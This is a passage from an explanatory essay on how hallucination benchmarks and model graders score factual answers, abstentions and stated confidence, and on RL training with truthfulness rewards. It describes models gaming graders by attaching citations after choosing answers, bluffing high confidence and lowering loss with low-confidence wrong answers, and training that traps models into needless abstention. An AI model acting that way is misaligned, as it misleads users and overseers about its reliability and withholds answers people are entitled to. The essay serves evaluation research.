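The *Nature* version tests the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The experimenters also tried a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges its answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the remedy lowered every model's score, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.5, equivalent to a penalty of 1, the remedy raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

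An announced penalty can make a cautious model look better to a developer, but it didn't make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the remedy all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a much weaker response to the threshold in 12 small open models. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged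 0.037.

These models had at most 8 billion parameters, so we can infer little about the best current systems from this result. It does show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing the penalty. Moon reports a related result from *I-CALM* (2026), where a reward for abstaining affected selective answering far more than the penalty for errors did. Training doesn't always fix the problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt to train a model on several announced thresholds didn't make it behave differently at each one.

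*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that changing the rewards can't help, because a language model must always generate text and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. This goes too far, since "I don't know" is also text, and GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the SimpleQA questions.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes a better objection, that a model can abstain instead of making an error only if something inside it distinguishes its errors from its correct answers. Researchers have found that models make some errors with high internal confidence. In those cases the model's estimate of *p* is wrong, and a penalty can't make it use information it lacks. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) similarly accepts that abstaining helps but denies that calibration alone can correct a false picture of the world.

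*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both missing knowledge and bad incentives but never separate the two empirically. Its own experiment compares obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. The model can retrieve about equally little in both, but the honest answer differs between them.

### What an excuse does to the threshold

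Suppose graders waive the penalty for a share *q* of false answers because they consider them reasonable. A false answer then costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average instead of *L*, and the model should answer when *p* exceeds

(1 − *q*)*L* / (1 + (1 − *q*)*L*).

With *L* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, the average penalty is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. A model that previously had to be 75% sure to answer should now give many answers that are more likely to be false than true. If graders excused every error, the threshold would be zero, as it is under accuracy scoring.

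Reducing the penalty for excused errors lowers the threshold less than waiving it does. If excused errors receive a fifth of the full penalty and graders excuse 80% of errors, the average penalty is 1.08 and the threshold is about 0.52. Under a full waiver, the designer could bring the threshold back to 0.75 by raising *L* to 15, because graders would still penalize a fifth of errors, making the average penalty across all errors 3. But that works only while *q* stays at 0.8.

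It may not stay there, because a model gains by raising *q*. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right and *L* = 3, increasing *q* from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the expected score from 0.20 to 0.35. To gain as much from accuracy, the model would have to become about nine percentage points more likely to be right.

A model can raise *q* harmlessly by consulting better sources. A larger share of its errors will then have good reasons behind them, and it will usually make fewer errors. But it could also raise *q* by searching for phrases that are likely to bring up a supporting page, or by choosing an answer first and attaching a citation afterwards. The more a grader relies on how well supported an answer looks, the more an excuse rewards these tactics. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that rewards favouring length and confidence over accuracy can be expected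 to encourage detailed fabrications.

A defender of excuses could correctly object that *q* should vary between answers. If graders excused an error only when the model's evidence had made the answer at least 75% likely, the excuse would cover only answers the model should have given anyway, and the threshold would stay at 0.75. An excuse therefore lowers the threshold only if graders extend it to answers with weaker evidence. Graders could easily make this mistake, because it is much clearer from a log that a page gave 18:00 than how often such pages are right.

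Excusing reasonable errors weakens a model's incentive to keep checking, even if graders identify those errors perfectly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, and a model is 80% sure of its answer but could become 95% sure with one more search. The search would raise its expected score from 0.20 to 0.80. If graders waive the penalty entirely, the search raises the score only from 0.80 to 0.95. If the time and money spent on the search are worth 0.3 points, searching is worthwhile only when the penalty applies. Graders could prevent this by refusing the excuse to a model that skipped an easy search, but they would have to judge which searches were easy.

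### Scoring the stated confidence

A designer can ask the model how confident it is and score that number instead of judging whether an error was reasonable. One reason to do so is that a reward based only on correctness treats all wrong answers alike, even though *CalibraRL* (2026) found them at all levels of confidence, including many above 0.8.

Under the quadratic score, a model that states confidence *r* loses (1 − *r*)² if its answer is true and *r*² if it is false.

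| Stated confidence | Loss if true | Loss if false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

If the answer's real chance of being true is *p*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on the number the model states. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when *r* = *p*, so the model minimizes its expected loss by reporting its actual confidence. A model that is 70% sure has an expected loss of 0.21 if it says 70% and 0.29 if it says 99%.

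A false answer at 99% confidence therefore loses twice as much as one at 70%, and nobody has to decide whether either was reasonable. For B, if the website is right on 95% of days, a model that says "18:00" with 95% confidence loses only 0.0475 per answer on average, even though it loses 0.90 on a day the museum closes early. Stating any other confidence would increase its average loss. A model that claimed 95% confidence for guesses that were right 5% of the time would lose about 0.86 per answer on average.

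Moon notes that scores under which honest reporting is optimal are mixtures of threshold scores. The quadratic score, for example, can be derived by drawing a threshold *t* uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and giving *t* points for an abstention, 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. The model answers whenever its stated confidence *r* is above *t*, so stating a confidence amounts to deciding in advance at which thresholds it would answer. Its average score is 1 − (1 − *r*)²/2 if the answer is true and 1/2 − *r*²/2 if it is false. In both cases, the amount subtracted is half the quadratic loss.

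Adding an excuse makes honesty suboptimal. If graders waive the loss for a share *q* of false answers, the best number to report is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

With *q* = 0.8, a model that is 70% sure should claim to be 92% sure. A model that is 37.5% sure should claim exactly 75%, which matches the earlier result that the excuse lowers a 75% threshold to 37.5%.

If a designer uses the quadratic score alone, a model could give an absurd answer to every question, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. The *Nature* version makes the same point about calibration error, a related measure of how well stated confidence matches accuracy. A simple fix is to add a point for a true answer. An honest model's expected score is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², so it does best by giving its most probable answer. But people who ignore low confidence figures would still act on bad guesses, so a chatbot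 may also need a threshold for abstaining.

### Unlucky errors and systematic ones

Even if fairness to the model is no reason to excuse unlucky answers like B, one might still worry that penalizing them would train a model to stop using good sources.

Luck alone probably wouldn't do that. Suppose training includes 1,000 closing-time questions, and each website independently has a 95% chance of being right. With *L* = 3, a model that trusts the websites can expect to gain 950 points for true answers and lose 150 for false ones, for a total of 800. Chance typically moves that total by only about 28 points. Abstaining would earn nothing, so training still favours reading the website and reporting the closing time listed there. The 150 lost points don't change which behaviour is best, because a model with the same evidence could avoid losing them only by giving up far more.

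Luck matters more in small tests. On ten such questions, the expected total is 8 points, with typical variation of nearly 3, so one early closing could reverse the order of two models. Excusing reasonable errors would reduce that noise, but so would asking more questions.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but often they aren't, because a single flaw in the training data can produce thousands of errors in the same direction. Suppose developers supply a document with every question, 40% of the documents are outdated, and the reference answers reflect current facts. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model that answers from the documents averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 per question. A model that answers from memory and is right 80% of the time averages 0.2, so the flat penalty trains models to ignore the documents.

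This lesson would be sensible if users' documents were equally unreliable. But if they are right 98% of the time, trusting them would earn 0.92 per question, and training has taught the model a bad habit. The result would be worse if the questions came only from reversals, like the 317 that Ahmed and colleagues collected, because every document would be wrong. A set of museum questions drawn only from days with early closing could teach a model to read "18:00", find no notice and answer "16:00" anyway, because guessing the reference answer would be rewarded.

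Excusing errors that a document supports doesn't fix this. If graders waive the penalty for those errors, trusting the documents earns 0.6 per question, while relying on memory still earns only 0.2 because errors that contradict the document are still penalized. The model would learn to repeat documents even when it had good reason to doubt them. It makes more sense to correct the training data, for instance by supplying documents about as reliable as the ones users will supply. To test reading, developers can ask which closing time the page gives, so that the reference answer matches the page.

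Wrong reference answers also cause systematic errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that found errors in 6.49% of questions on average and 57% in virology, though the virology sample was small. Suppose every error were a wrong reference answer and graders deducted 3 points for each answer they marked wrong. A model that always gave the truth would average 0.74 points per question overall, but −1.28 in virology, where it would do better to abstain from questions it could answer correctly. An excuse for reasonable errors wouldn't reliably help, because a grader who trusts the reference answer may not see why the model's answer was reasonable.

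### What outcomes can't show

A score that depends only on an answer's text and truth must give A and the lucky guess in C the same number of points, however large the penalty for false answers is. The penalty discourages guessing only because wrong guesses lose points. If one in twenty guesses at a closing time is right, guessing with *L* = 3 loses an average of 2.8 points per question, so a well-trained model would stop guessing, but any guess that happened to be right would still earn the full point.

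Asking for a confidence level helps if the guesser is honest. Under the quadratic score, a model that answered "16:00" with 5% confidence would lose 0.90 even though it was right, while a model that had read the notice and stated 99% would lose almost nothing. A guesser that bluffed and stated 99% would get the same score for C as the model that had read it, and would be penalized for the bluff only on days when its guess was wrong.

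Even a long record of results can't always distinguish luck from knowledge. Suppose one model reads museum websites, which are right 95% of the time, while the earlier model relies only on the fact that 95 of the city's 100 museums close at 18:00. If both answer "18:00" with 95% confidence and are right equally often, they will get the same average under every score discussed here. But under the knowledge-based rule, the first model's true answers pass and the earlier model's true answers fail. The results would differ if some museums moved their closing time to 17:00 and updated their websites, since only the model that reads the websites would change its answers.

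## Tests of models used as truthfulness graders

The scoring calculations assumed a grader that knows which answers are true. Often the grader is another language model, trained on much the same text as the model it grades, and it is more likely to make mistakes on some answers than on others. A grader that looks up the museum will easily catch the careless answer D, "20:00", because no page supports that time. But it will probably accept answer B, "18:00", as true, because the website supports it.

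In a shared error, the grader and the model it grades both accept the same false claim. The grader then doesn't consider whether the error is excusable, because it doesn't detect one. Shared errors are especially likely when the false answer is reasonable, because stronger misleading evidence makes the answer more reasonable and is also more likely to mislead the grader.

### A thousand graded answers

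As an invented example, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are true, 200 are reasonable but false, and 100 are careless and false. The grader flags as false 5% of the true answers, 30% of the reasonable but false ones, and 90% of the careless ones. It then excuses 80% of the flagged answers that had good evidence behind them and, by mistake, 20% of the flagged careless ones.

| | Answers | Flagged as false | Excused | Penalized |
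|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 700 | 35 | 28 | 7 |
| Reasonable false | 200 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Careless false | 100 | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 185 | 94 | 91 |

Without excuses, the grader marks 81.5% of the answers as truthful, when 70% actually are. It passes 150 false answers, 140 of which are reasonable ones like B.

Counting excused answers as passes raises the pass rate to 90.9%. The penalties are also better targeted, since careless answers make up 79% of the penalized ones, up from 49%. True answers usually have good evidence behind them, so a grader that wrongly judges one false tends to excuse it as a reasonable error. As a result, 28 of the 35 true answers flagged as false are not penalized. But the number of false answers that pass rises from 150 to 216, which is nearly a quarter of all passes.

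A penalty excuse would apply to the same 94 answers and leave the reported figure at 81.5%, still 11.5 points too high. A reader also couldn't use the number of excused answers to estimate how many reasonable false answers the model gave, because only 48 of the 94 were of that kind, and the model gave 200 of them in total.

### How often models share errors

The 30% in the example is how often a grader avoids the answerer's mistake. Nobody seems to have measured that rate for reasonable but false answers, though *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models make the same mistakes in general. The study compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of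 the time. More accurate models matched more often, even if they came from different companies.

The overlap was even greater on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed the same question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was attractive.

Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem, because they offer only a few ways to be wrong. Kim and colleagues also used questions from MMLU, which has known errors, so some of the answer keys are probably wrong. When two good models give the same answer to a question with a wrong key and are marked wrong, they may both be right. This could partly explain why the more accurate models agree more.

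Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect grading by having one model act as the judge, with its answers as the key for marking the others. This method marks a wrong answer correct whenever the judge made the same mistake, and marks a correct answer wrong whenever the judge got the question wrong. The following invented figures assume a judge that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives the same wrong answer as another model about 60% of the time when both are wrong.

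| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge is right | 65 | 77 |
| Right, but the judge is wrong | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong, with the same answer as the judge | 9 | 4 |
| Wrong, with a different answer | 21 | 6 |
| Real accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 74% | 81% |

The judge's grades show a 7-point gap between the models, but the real gap is 20 points. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Most graders could do better than this, because they see the answer they are marking and may revise their own answer in response. But a grader with no other source of truth cannot reliably credit a correct answer to a question it would get wrong itself.

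### Grading with and without the correct answer

One remedy is to give the grader a reference answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, measured how much this helps. They had four small open-weight models rate a correct and a wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions from 1 to 5, once with the correct answer in the model's instructions and once without. The questions came from three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA.

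| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Mean rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Mean rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap between the means | 1.59 | 3.30 |

Without a reference, wrong answers scored on average between 2 ("mostly inaccurate") and 3 ("partially truthful"). The four models also agreed only weakly with each other when they had no reference, at 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

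The improvement on correct answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the models were given a reference, the correct answer they rated was a copy of it. The instructions also changed, from rating how truthful the answer was to rating how consistent it was with the reference. The drop for wrong answers is better evidence, since the models had to notice a conflict between two different texts.

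Other audits confirm that comparing an answer with a reference is fairly easy. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) used GPT-5 to grade exam questions and compared its grades with those of a simple program on 70,431 answers to questions with whole-number solutions. The two agreed 99.3% of the time. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model grader and a human agreed on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of factual question.

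Longer answers are harder to grade. When Ibrahim and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grading of 235 conversational answers, it agreed with one human rater 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%, although its instructions included both the correct answer and the expected wrong one. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a grader on legal answers and gave it the official solutions. The grader wrongly passed only 0.9% of the answers but wrongly failed 10.8%, often because an answer was correct but less specific than the reference. As a result, it marked 62.1% of the answers correct, while the human raters marked 72.0% correct.

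Giving a grader a reference can make it too strict instead of too lenient. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports that graders without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while graders that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out.

In most of these audits, the human raters worked from the same reference as the model. High agreement between them and the model shows that the grader can match an answer to a reference, but not that the reference is true. In the museum example, the grade depends largely on the reference writer's source. If the writer had seen the notice, even a weak grader can fail answer B, because it only has to notice that 18:00 and 16:00 are different times. But if the writer copied the website, a better grader will more reliably fail answer A, which is true. When people ask a chatbot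 their own questions, there is usually no reference.

### Reasons for wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 model graders on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Human annotators had compared the responses in each pair on truthfulness, naturalness, relevance, safety and overall quality, each time choosing the better response or recording a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best grader of truthfulness, scoring 53.2 out of 100 on a measure that weights the three possible verdicts equally. A program that always gave the annotators' most common verdict would have scored 29.4.

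The graders also explained their verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues showed 390 of these explanations to people who couldn't see the responses and asked which verdict each one supported. When the grader's verdict was wrong, these readers inferred that verdict 87% of the time and the correct one only 2% of the time. The explanations matched the verdicts but gave readers almost no sign of the graders' mistakes. A grader that passes B could likewise write, accurately, that the museum's own website gives 18:00.

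Asking the graders for explanations didn't reliably improve their verdicts either. When they assessed each quality separately, requiring explanations lowered their scores for truthfulness by 4.6 points on average.

A grader is counted as wrong here when it disagrees with a single annotator, whose work a second person reviewed, so some of the disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes. The annotation guidelines excluded examples that needed extensive fact-checking. Reasonable false answers often need it, so the benchmark probably contains few of them.

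### Telling belief and evidence from truth

To apply the knowledge-based rule, a grader must judge whether an answer is true separately from whether the evidence supported it. Even when a grader has the museum's correct closing time, 16:00, it must still recognize that the website supported 18:00.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested a related ability with a benchmark called KaBLE. Its 13,000 questions put each of 1,000 true and false sentences into 13 kinds of question about facts, beliefs and knowledge. The models of that time scored 54.4% at acknowledging that a user held a false belief stated in the first person, and 80.7% on beliefs attributed to somebody else. The models also had a weak grasp of the principle that a person can know only what is true.

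A later version of the study, published in 2025, covered 24 models. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that the newer ones, from GPT-4o onwards, were about 91% accurate at checking facts. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. This may be a habit developers encouraged rather than a confusion about belief, since people usually want a chatbot to point out their mistakes.

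Grading is closer to the third-person questions, because the grader is assessing another model. On those questions, the newer models' accuracy fell by 1.6% when the belief was false, compared with 15.5% for the older ones. This suggests that a current grader can report another model's belief even when it is false. KaBLE didn't test whether a model can judge how well evidence supports a claim, which is the harder part of assessing grounds. The models' weak grasp of the concept of knowledge in the 2024 results is another reason to ask about truth and support separately, instead of asking whether the model "knew" the closing time.

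*Assertion and Belief* examines which rule of assertion models follow. It uses sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to how such sentences sound defective, as Williamson's sentence about rain does. The experimenters asked 12 models whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she said one. Like people, the models accepted it less often than an ordinary sentence and more often than a contradiction. When Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models using step-by-step reasoning.

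The models then rated how likely Robin was to say various things in 12 situations. In one, Robin has inspection results showing that a glass walkway is safe, but she doesn't believe them. A rule that requires only good evidence lets her say it is safe, whereas the belief rule lets her say it isn't. Nearly all the models predicted she would say it wasn't safe. Across the 12 situations, most models' ratings fitted the belief rule better than the evidence rule. When one family of models used reasoning, its ratings fitted both rules about equally well.

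The experiment is only weak evidence that graders would apply a belief rule, which would excuse a careless false answer as long as the model sincerely believed it. The models rated what Robin was *likely* to say, and a frightened person probably would say that the walkway is dangerous, whether or not she ought to. The experiment also can't show whether models would enforce a factive rule, because neither of the two rules it compared requires truth.

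In a second test, which may matter more for grading, the experimenters asked the models which situations could have led Robin to say the odd sentence about the gate. With reasoning on, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations in which, by their own earlier ratings, she would not have said it. Many of their reasoning traces mentioned Moore, and the experimenters conclude that the models were applying a remembered rule about the sentence instead of thinking about the speaker. Larger proprietary models might behave differently, and a trace doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Still, a grader that can state the knowledge-based rule correctly may not apply it consistently, so developers should test it on actual answers.

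### Grading the grader

A grader's verdict is also a claim, so it can be reasonable but false. If the grader's stored answer is 18:00 and it marks answer A as false, its verdict is false but well supported, which is the same kind of error as B. A grader can also be right by luck, for instance if it fails D without checking anything. Whoever assesses the grader therefore needs a rule for reasonable false verdicts. Those assessments are claims too, so someone could ask for a rule to grade them, and so on without end.

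In practice, the regress does little harm if each new check uses evidence that the previous one lacked. Once one model has read the museum's website, having more models read it adds almost nothing. Someone who phones the museum can settle the matter in a minute. The caller could also be wrong, perhaps because a new employee answers, but not for the same reasons as the grader.

There is less reason to excuse a grader's reasonable mistakes than those of the models it grades. In the 1,000-answer example, the grader gave 185 wrong verdicts, and in 140 of them it passed a reasonable but false answer. If its assessors excused those 140 because the evidence was misleading, they would overlook three-quarters of its errors, and the reported score would still be 11.5 points too high. A developer deciding whether to replace the grader may care how reasonable its mistakes were, but anyone correcting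 the score has to count all of them.

### Search, "cannot tell" and panels

When there is no reference, a grader could search the web. The studies by Guerra, Mikhailov and their colleagues didn't give graders a search tool, so the best evidence comes from models that use documents to answer questions. Ahmed, Hu and their colleagues found that outdated or conflicting pages can mislead even recent models. A grader that searches for the user's question will probably find the same website the model did. It may do better if it looks for evidence against the answer, by searching for today's closures and special notices.

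What the grader reads can also affect its verdict in other ways. Guerra and colleagues had models rate the same answers with and without reading a discussion of the question among six people. On TruthfulQA, one grader became more generous when all six were right and harsher when all six were wrong, while four others, including GPT-4o, did the opposite. The model's log might have a similar effect, but the grader has to read it to judge the model's grounds. Guerra and colleagues suggest that graders first rate an answer without the extra material, then report whether seeing it changes the rating. Under the knowledge-based rule, the grader could record whether the answer is true before opening the log.

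A "cannot tell" verdict helps only if the grader detects its own uncertainty. The grader has no reason to doubt B, because an official website supports it. Graders may also underuse a neutral option. The annotators for *PRIMEAPE* judged the two responses equally truthful in 72.4% of pairs, and the model graders called ties far less often than people did, though a tie isn't quite the same as "cannot tell". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested whether a specialized decision model could pass difficult cases to language models. This helped little, partly because the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

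Taking a majority vote among several graders, a popular remedy, can make the grading of reasonable false answers less accurate, even if the graders' errors are completely independent. Suppose three graders like the one in the 1,000-answer example vote on each answer. Each catches 30% of the reasonable false answers, but a majority catches only 21.6%. Voting amplifies the more common verdict, and most of the graders judge B to be true. The panel catches more of the careless answers and wrongly flags fewer true ones, but it passes 85.5% of all answers, which is further from the true 70% than the single grader's 81.5%. If the panel instead failed every answer that at least one grader had flagged, it would pass 66.9%. This is close to 70% only because the 100 true answers it failed would roughly offset the 69 false ones it passed.

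Real graders' errors aren't independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between graders' errors when they chose the better of two responses. With *n* graders and an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries roughly as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Their main panel of ten had a correlation of 0.206, so it was worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, which makes three graders worth 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. Using different companies' models didn't help much, since the correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's.

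Mixing strong and weak models helped more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight graders to six leading ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-model panel was still more accurate, at 93.3%. On a second set of examples, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested, at 71.3%.

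In other tests, a vote among several models rarely beat the best single model. In the study of Colombian law, a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In *PRIMEAPE*, when one of the five best graders was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. The vote of those five was slightly less accurate overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, but slightly more accurate on truthfulness (53.6 compared with 53.2). Disagreement within a panel may still help choose which answers a person should check, but this would miss any answer on which the whole panel makes the same error.

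### Human audits

People can check a sample of the grader's verdicts and use the results to correct its score. The sample has to include answers that the grader passed. In the 1,000-answer example, 18.4% of the 815 passes are false and 18.9% of the 185 flagged answers are true. The corrected estimate is

0.815 × 0.816 + 0.185 × 0.189 = 0.70,

which is the real figure. Checking 200 passes and 50 flagged answers would usually be enough to get within five points of it.

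Reviewing only the answers the grader failed would make the reported score less accurate, even if every correction were right. Auditors may be tempted to do this because developers complain about those answers. They would restore the 35 true answers that the grader had wrongly flagged, raising the score from 81.5% to 85%, but would miss the false answers it had passed.

Guerra and colleagues recommend testing the grader on answers whose truth is already known. Kim and colleagues would run a separate test for each combination of grader and model, because a grader's errors depend on how similar it is to the model it is grading. The test should include many reasonable false answers. If all its false answers were careless, the grader would appear to catch 90% of falsehoods when it really catches half of those the model produces.

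The auditors also need better evidence than the grader had. If they looked only at the museum's website and similar pages, they would find the 10 careless answers among the passes and miss the 140 reasonable ones. For answers like B, they would have to phone the museum or look for the notice, which takes longer and limits how many answers they can check.

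## Training experiments with truthfulness rewards

A grader's errors do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because training changes the model to fit them. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a grader gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of answer more common. Experiments show what real models learn from each reward, whereas the scoring calculations covered only an ideal test-taker. Most of the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

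### Separate rewards for abstentions and errors

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a true answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer, so an ideal model would answer whenever it was more than 50% sure. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages, and a larger Llama model judged their answers against reference answers. The table compares each model before and after training.

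| Model | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, with web pages | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 7.7% → 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, from memory | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 15.4% → 45.0% |
| Qwen 7B, with web pages | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% | 12.6% → 32.3% |
| Llama 70B, with web pages | 58.5% → 57.9% | 26.4% → 17.3% | 15.1% → 24.8% |

Errors fell mostly because the models abstained more. Only the 8B Llama model gave many more correct answers, and only when it had web pages to read. The extra correct answers account for about a third of its drop in errors in that setting. It probably got better at reading the pages rather than learning new facts, because it gave slightly fewer correct answers from memory than before training.

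Abstaining more is still an improvement if the withheld answers would mostly have been false. Wei and colleagues also trained the 8B Llama model with a reward of −1 for both abstentions and errors. When given web pages, that version answered 60.3% of questions correctly and 39.5% falsely, and almost never abstained. The version that could abstain without penalty gave about 4 points fewer correct answers and 20 points fewer false ones.

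Increasing the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 raises the ideal confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%. When Wei and colleagues tried this, false answers fell by another 3.6 points, but correct ones fell by 6.1. A higher threshold should have roughly this effect, because the answers it newly withholds are 50% to 75% likely to be true. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that developers can trade accuracy against errors by adjusting this reward.

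Training can leave a model abstaining too often. The method in *TruthRL* samples several responses to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only false answers and abstentions, the method always favours the abstentions. *KARL* (2026) found that such groups dominate what a model learns about abstaining, so early in training it can fall into an "abstention trap" and stop trying questions it could have learned to answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from that group.

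Something like this may have happened when Wei and colleagues replaced their model grader with a simple rule-based one. The trained model answered 3.6% of the questions falsely and almost none correctly, and it abstained on the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that rule-based checkers tend to reject correct solutions, while model judges tend to accept wrong ones. When a checker rejects correct answers, it makes abstaining look better than it is.

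*KARL* lets the model explore what it can answer before it learns when to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies search agents and sets a separate reward for abstaining on each question. The reward is lower if an earlier version of the model was likely to get that question right.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the penalty for errors adjustable. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where a model should answer only if it is 99% sure. One model could serve both purposes if it followed a confidence threshold given in the prompt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to teach this by drawing a random threshold for each training example. The model made fewer errors as training progressed, but it did not learn to follow the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence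 Targets* claims that a different training method does make the model adjust.

All these rewards depend only on whether the answer is true, not on the model's grounds for it.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that added one point for a true answer to the quadratic score. The model always gave an answer and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. The training set was 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs in a third of the questions and both in another third, so the model often had to judge whether its evidence was complete. The baseline was the same model trained with a reward for correctness alone.

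| | Correctness reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Correct answers, six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The confidence reward didn't reduce errors on HotpotQA, but it made the model's confidence match its accuracy much more closely. That helps only if users, or a program that filters the answers, use the confidence numbers. On the six unfamiliar tests, the model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. Even on HotpotQA, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one only about 69% of the time, so anyone who discarded the low-confidence answers would lose many correct ones.

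Damani and colleagues prove that, in theory, the confidence term does not reduce accuracy, which agrees with the scoring calculations. But the proof covers only the best possible behaviour, which training may not reach. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this reward lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 40.0% to 32.8%, equivalent to about two of the 30 problems. Accuracy on a coding test fell by about 5 points. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy peaked around step 400 and then fell while the quadratic score kept improving. On one dataset, a model stated only confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

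When training with a quadratic loss lowers accuracy, part of the reason may be that a model can keep the loss low by giving wrong answers with low confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* recommends optimizing correctness and confidence separately, and reports good calibration without the drop in accuracy.

These results provide little evidence about museum answer B. A model can notice that the evidence is incomplete when a paragraph has been removed, but the museum's website gives a complete answer that is wrong today.

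### Denying credit to lucky answers

Mathematics is a good place to test whether to withhold credit from answers that are correct by luck, because a solution can reach the right number by an invalid method. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They were most concerned about "miracle steps", where the correct result appears without a derivation. In one example, a model solves an incorrect equation it had set up, gets x = −827, and writes the correct value, x = 73, in the next step.

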